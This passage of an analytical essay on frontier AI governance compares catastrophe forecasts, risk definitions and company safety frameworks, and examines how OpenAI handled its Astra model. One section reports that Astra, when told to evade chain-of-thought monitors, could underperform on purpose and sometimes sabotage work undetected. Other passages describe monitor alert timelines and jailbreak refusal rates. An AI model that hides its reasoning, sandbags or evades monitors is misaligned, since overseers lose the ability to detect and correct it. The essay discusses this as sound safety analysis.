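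| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7%, if a new trial finds that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed |

The closeness of the medians is less reassuring than it looks because the sources are not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both surveys and recommended the superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model. Individual estimates also varied widely. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents gave baseline estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range that narrowed after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts.

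Conditional forecasts need particular caution. Most participants in the July 2025 study thought AI would not match the best virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The condition had therefore been met, and the experts' forecast, read literally, put the risk for 2028 at 1.5%. But Parry's respondents, surveyed after o3's result, still gave a baseline of 0.3% for the same year. The panels were different, but a likely explanation is that the earlier experts pictured a much more capable AI when they imagined one passing the test. The earlier experts also gave a lower risk, 1.25%, for a world in which AI lets half of all nonexperts make a virus in a laboratory, which is surely a more alarming ability than a high score on written questions.

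The trial's results changed opinions only modestly, which seems about right for a small trial of one part of the problem. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results best and virologists worst, though the groups were too small to be sure of the ranking. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks, and about 5% did. Knowing how to do laboratory work evidently doesn't make someone good at guessing how often beginners will manage it, and it may not help much in guessing how often terrorists will.

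### Published estimates of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Two of the models cover disruption of infrastructure, one for small targets and one for large. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. To get the chance of success, the researchers broke the attack into steps and estimated the chance of each step given success at the one before, which avoids wrongly treating the steps as independent.

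They then asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI able to solve problems up to a certain difficulty on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. Repeating this for the other eight models would have taken too long, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts for those. The prompt in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), has the simulated expert treat a given problem as the hardest the AI can solve, allow for time lost to the AI's errors, and then give a lowest, highest and best estimate.

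The best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine models, with the largest increase in phishing. Expected losses fell in the other two, which covered espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the drop came from the experts' ranges being too narrow. None of the four inputs drove the increase in every model, so a forecast based only on the chance of success would miss much of it.

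The human and simulated experts agreed closely on probabilities, within 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the overall increase in risk based on the humans' estimates was sometimes more than ten times as large. One human expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

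Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but their models are still useful for finding where people disagree. The models also include a setting for an AI that can solve every problem in both benchmarks, and expected losses were significantly higher there than in the setting for the best AI of 2025. Such an AI was hypothetical in 2025, but it is probably closer to Astra than the best AI of that year is.

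### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds with 272 AI specialists from 37 countries, starting in September 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the subject divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or the global collapse of democracy.

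On average, they gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, and a 12% chance if they added practical, cost-effective ones. The figures for dangerous capabilities, the category that includes self-proliferation, were almost the same. At a constant rate, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, far above the epidemic forecasts.

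Much of the gap comes from the definitions. The Delphi category covers every kind of weapon as well as cyberattacks, and $100 billion is a much lower bar than a million deaths, which would equal almost $9 trillion at the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses. An expert could have been thinking of a single very expensive cyberattack, so we cannot convert the 21% into expected deaths.

The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues point out that their participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. If the 18 risks that participants gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the outcomes are probably correlated,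 but most participants probably would not have accepted a number close to that. The study is better evidence of which risks specialists rank highest than of how likely any of them is.

### How much harm counts

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two thresholds and adds that a fall in share prices doesn't count as property loss. Both laws apply only to certain routes to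 harm, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

| Source | People | Money | Money divided by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
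| Parry and colleagues, large outbreak | At least 100,000 killed | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic harm | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

If the two halves of each definition are supposed to be about equally bad, the value of a life implied in the last column varies a thousandfold, though the definitions weren't intended to put a price on a life. The same event can therefore meet one definition and not another. An outage that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic in the Delphi study but would probably fall short of OpenAI's severe harm. A poisoning that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition but not the Delphi study's.

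None of the company or legal definitions in the table is a complete risk threshold, because none gives a numerical probability. "Foreseeable and material", for example, doesn't specify whether one chance in a thousand is enough. OpenAI's definition of severe harm describes the size of an event, although Righetti applies it to expected deaths and concludes that an extra 12,000 a year, valued at about $100 billion, would meet it. An epidemic that killed two million people would be severe whether its yearly chance was 0.15% or 1%, so the definition can't show whether an increase in that chance is acceptable.

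The phrase "single incident" also fits self-sustaining AI badly. A population of agents that stole $2 billion in thousands of small frauds might never cause an incident large enough to count.

### Risk thresholds or capability thresholds

Other dangerous industries set limits on the probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

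Such a limit for AI would let a regulator compare the risks from biology and cyberattacks in the same units and put the most effort where it prevents the most harm. A developer that had committed to a limit in advance could not decide after testing that whatever risk it found was acceptable. An explicit limit would also make it clear that every release accepts some risk. Capability thresholds also depend on guesses about probabilities, but readers can't see them. For example, a company that draws its line at help for novices has already made a judgment about how many novices might attack.

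Murray and colleagues add that a company that measures only capability can't say how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But the tiers it publishes describe abilities and contain no probabilities, so outsiders can't check the estimates.

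The case for capability thresholds is mostly practical. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a sensible standard: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Forecasters whose estimates differ 200-fold can't meet that standard, but two teams counting successful attacks on the same test network have a much better chance. Koessler and colleagues also worry that a risk limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the epidemic example, a developer that halved each of its guesses for attempts, deaths and safeguard failures would cut its risk estimate to an eighth, and events over the next ten years would be unlikely to prove the lower estimate wrong.

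Borrowing a limit from another industry doesn't solve the problem either. Spread over about eight billion people, the 40,000 expected deaths in the example give each person a yearly risk of death of five in a million, well below the level the British nuclear rule calls unacceptable. Under the same rule, even 8,000 expected deaths a year would count as broadly acceptable. Regulators wrote the rule for people exposed to a single plant, and it makes no sense for an event that could kill millions of people at once. For such events, regulators would need a limit on how often an event of a given size may happen, which some industries also have.

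Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. In the epidemic example, suppose society will accept at most 1,000 extra expected deaths a year. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success, the AI can raise the chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.11%. If safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting its help, it can raise the chance to 0.2% for the rest. No trial could detect either change directly, so testers would have to work out what it implied for easier tasks, such as how many more novices complete one stage. That step needs judgment too, but the capability threshold would then have a stated reason.

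This compromise is the best available for now, provided that companies publish their inputs as well as the result. Outsiders could then argue about the number of attackers, which intelligence agencies may know something about, without redoing the laboratory tests. The estimates are more trustworthy for comparing safeguards than for setting absolute limits. In the July 2025 study, experts thought that better-protected models with closed weights, together with mandatory screening of DNA orders, would cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in the scenario where half of nonexperts can make a virus. Those safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline, and that fraction would be the same if all three probabilities were ten times too high.

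## What is done when a threshold is crossed

Developers specify which protections must be in place if a model reaches each capability threshold. These requirements can apply while a company trains and tests the model, when its own staff start using it, when the company releases it, and for as long as the company stores the weights.

Rules about release deal mainly with misuse by customers. They would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test with the usual safeguards off. Based on tests it ran afterward, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the break-in. Developers also have to start protecting the weights well before release, because a thief who copies an unfinished model may get most of its abilities.

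The main worries with a pandemic AI are release and theft, because the model needs suppliers and equipment outside the company to do harm. A cyberwarfare AI can do damage from inside the company's test environment. A self-sustaining AI might copy its weights out of the company, so the developer would have to contain it before testing whether it could.

### Three versions of the rule

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong security controls during development for a model that reaches the High threshold. If the model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment before staff use it on a large scale. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development, even if OpenAI does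 not plan to release it.

To show that the safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI staff write a report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the estimated remaining risk. For misuse, they can argue that users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misalignment, they can argue, for example, that the model reliably follows instructions or has no way to reach anything it could damage. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

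The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework never states how much assurance is enough. The framework's standard, "sufficiently minimize", would be right for any dangerous capability, so it doesn't tell a reader whether a filter must stop 90% of attackers or 99.9%. The objection is correct, and as a result an outsider can check whether OpenAI wrote a report but not whether the safeguards passed.

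Google's rule depends more openly on judgment. The company assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and decides whether it is acceptable. At critical capability levels, it bases the decision on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This lets Google adapt the protections to the model, and reviewers can see the weak steps in a good safety case. But Google has a conflict of interest, because it both writes and judges the safety case and earns money from the release.

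Anthropic used to have the strictest rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic therefore breaks no promise if it fails to follow a recommendation that its competitors have ignored.

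### Whether one company should stop alone

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective-action problem. If one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

If one company withholds its model while rivals don't, the effect on misuse depends on how many of its users switch to a rival with weaker safeguards, and how much more harm they do there. Suppose a share x of users switch, and each then does r times as much harm as before. Harm from the company's original users falls only if x × r is less than 1. If r is 2, harm falls by 40% when 30% of users switch and rises by 20% when 60% do.

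Critics reply that every developer can use this argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. The company that wants to continue also gets to estimate x and r. And a company that will stop only if its rivals do gives them no reason to stop first.

Anthropic's reason is a good one for not promising an indefinite pause, which a company would probably abandon under pressure anyway. It is a much weaker reason to refuse short pauses or fixed minimum protections. It is also weaker for training than for release, because a company that suspends a badly isolated test avoids an accident of its own without making accidents at its rivals more likely.

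OpenAI now makes a similar argument. On November 30 it warned that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposed that all leading developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed limits, but did not specify where the first limit would be or what evidence would be enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* had already called for labs to act together and for governments to change their incentives. Yet OpenAI had suspended some training on its own for two weeks in the summer, and it still released one of the world's strongest models in September. Such a short pause is only a small test of the argument, but it shows that a leading company can pause briefly and stay competitive.

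### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, mostly because it can find and exploit zero-days. This was the first test of the strictest part of any current company policy. OpenAI's framework has no safeguard standard for Critical models and requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified one.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the break-in at Hugging Face, disclosed in July | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
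| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller ones |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group |

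OpenAI tightened security by isolating programs written by its models, cutting risky work off from the internet, and designing its networks so that a break-in to one part would not give access to the rest. Automated monitors checked all of Astra's work with tools, including its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also encrypted stored copies of Astra and, according to its system card, required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

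When OpenAI announced the designation on September 1, it warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it. If it flags an action by software that uses the model directly, the task is stopped.

### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

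OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule out that it is. If OpenAI applied that approach, the rule took effect on August 7. But OpenAI did not halt Astra's development that day. It paused only the work that fell short of the new security requirements, and eleven days later it confirmed that some of Astra's training met them and was continuing.

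That could still comply with the rule if OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then. It may have had one in some form, because it had been defining stronger requirements since the Hugging Face incident. Its August announcements list individual controls but no general standard for Critical models comparable to the High standard in the framework. On a literal reading, OpenAI either broke its rule or relied on a standard that outsiders have not seen.

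OpenAI's September account ties the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions the pause alongside the framework's commitment to stop at Critical, which makes it look like the halt the rule required. The longer hold on the largest run is better evidence of restraint, because that run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place, then ended the hold four days before it formally designated Astra Critical.

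OpenAI also missed a step it had set itself. In the 2025 framework, it said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI released Astra under the old version. An update in the spring, when no model's release depended on it, would have made the halt rule much easier to apply.

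OpenAI did make a real sacrifice by slowing down, so it followed the rule's purpose more closely than its wording. But that purpose was to ensure that the safeguards were good enough, and the evidence on whether they were is mixed.

OpenAI tested how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol refused when users tried to trick them into giving forbidden cyber help. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Someone who made ten independent attempts would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰), so refusals alone would not be enough. This figure isn't an estimate of how often real attackers succeed, because the test attempts were deliberately difficult and the public product also has filters and account bans.

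During training and testing, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to stop the activity. The combined hour is much shorter than the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest run through AISI's hardest network, but much longer than the 16 minutes in which a model reached industrial controls in Booz Allen's laboratory. In the public product, the monitor can stop an action automatically.

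The weakest part of the case is the monitors' reliance on Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI notes that Astra was following instructions, and that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it drew about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol. That is reassuring about Astra's tendencies, but the monitors are there in case those tendencies are worse than the tests suggested, and in that case Astra might evade them.

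### Relaxing protections because a rival lacks them

The OpenAI framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one more model achieve less if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

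*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the clause, though it doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards stronger. The clause is useful because a company that can openly relax a rule has less reason to pretend it still follows the rule, and because the requirement to announce the change lets others object.

The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's protects little when the rival's are weak. If the rival's safeguards stop half of all attackers, OpenAI may lower its own from 90% to anything above 50%. If the rival publishes its weights, its safeguards stop almost nobody, and nearly any safeguards would count as stronger. The only real limit left is that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, and OpenAI judges that itself. Small increases from several companies could also add up. If five developers in turn each raise the risk by 3%, the total rises by 16%.

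Marginal risk can affect a decision even without the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the rule about public announcements doesn't cover that judgment. OpenAI defended Astra's release by pointing to its own safeguards, not to weaker ones elsewhere. Anyone reviewing a later release should ask how much of the argument for it depends on what rivals have done.

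### When an open-weight model reaches the same level

None of the three arguments OpenAI accepts about misuse works well for an open-weight model. Users can retrain it to stop refusing, nobody can monitor them, and the developer can't choose who they are. A developer that followed OpenAI's rule strictly could hardly publish the weights of a model that was High in biology. It would have to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous ability so thoroughly that retraining could not cheaply restore it. But many developers of open-weight models have not committed to such a rule.

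Safeguards on closed models therefore give defenders time to prepare. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which gives a rough idea of how much time. In October, OpenAI called this period a "defender's window" and urged governments to use it to get insecure software fixed and equip security teams.

The value of the window depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose safeguards prevent 90% of the harm a closed model could do, an equally capable open-weight model appears after five and a half months, and the harm at any time is proportional to the number of serious flaws still unfixed. If defenders halve that number every three months, the safeguards prevent about 65% of the total harm the capability would otherwise have done, but only about 24% if halving takes a year, as it might in power plants.

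In biology, a few months help less, because nobody can vaccinate people against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. The time is probably best spent on protections that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening DNA orders. If a self-sustaining AI ran on an open-weight model, cloud providers and banks would have to contain it, because its developer no longer could.

The first developer to cross a threshold has a duty to warn the people who will face the same ability without the developer's safeguards, but most company rules barely mention it. OpenAI did some of this by announcing its suspicions about Astra four weeks before release. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay.

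### Rewriting the rule as models approach it

Companies have good reasons to revise their rules. Most of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, according to Axios, when nobody had seen a model like Astra. Anthropic found that its preset levels were too ambiguous to apply. But when a company rewrites a rule just as it becomes burdensome to follow, the change may also relieve the company of that burden.

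OpenAI's plans since Astra are stricter in one respect and looser in another. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would cover far more training than a rule that applies only at Critical. But the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", and such a goal can't stop a run as "halt further development" was supposed to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, outlines protections for research, internal use and release. OpenAI had apparently not published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

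When the new version comes, it will probably be one that would have allowed Astra's release on September 3, since the people writing it know what safeguards Astra had. A more useful check is whether worse test results would have delayed the release, for example if Astra had refused only 80% of the attempts to trick it or had evaded the monitors more often. If no plausible result would have, the new rule merely describes what the company already does. A company could avoid this suspicion by deciding how it will respond to the next level before it has test results for the model likely to reach it.

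### What the law adds

As of December 2026, none of the main laws sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop. They mostly require companies to write and publish their own rules and to report when something goes wrong.

| Measure | Status | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
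| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but signing is a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Define risk tiers, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable |

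The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. This fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model by a month. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of these companies.

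California's law comes closest to naming the three capabilities. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers mass harm from a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. These resemble pandemic AI, cyberwarfare AI and self-sustaining AI, but none is the same. The law covers helping people make weapons from known pathogens, which the definition of pandemic AI leaves out. It includes cyberattacks on targets other than critical infrastructure. A model could also evade its developer's control briefly without being able to pay for its own computing. The law uses its list to define the harms a company must plan for, so a model with one of these abilities doesn't automatically trigger any particular protection.

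The EU code requires developers to assess risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and lists self-replication among the abilities they should consider. It is closer to a conditional rule than the state laws are, because a signatory is not supposed to proceed if it finds a risk unacceptable, although the developer decides what is acceptable.

SB 53 could in principle make a company's conditional rule legally binding, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It is unclear whether this covers OpenAI's promise to halt. That promise is in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's and the EU's requirements. OpenAI says the two documents jointly set out its practices, which could support the argument that both are binding, but it also says the Preparedness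 Framework may go beyond what the law requires.

If courts did enforce such promises, companies would have a reason to replace promises that are easy to break, such as halting development at a stated level, with vaguer ones that are almost impossible to break, such as managing risk appropriately. California's law partly guards against this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois's audits could help more, because an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether a Critical standard existed on August 7, which nobody outside the company can now tell.
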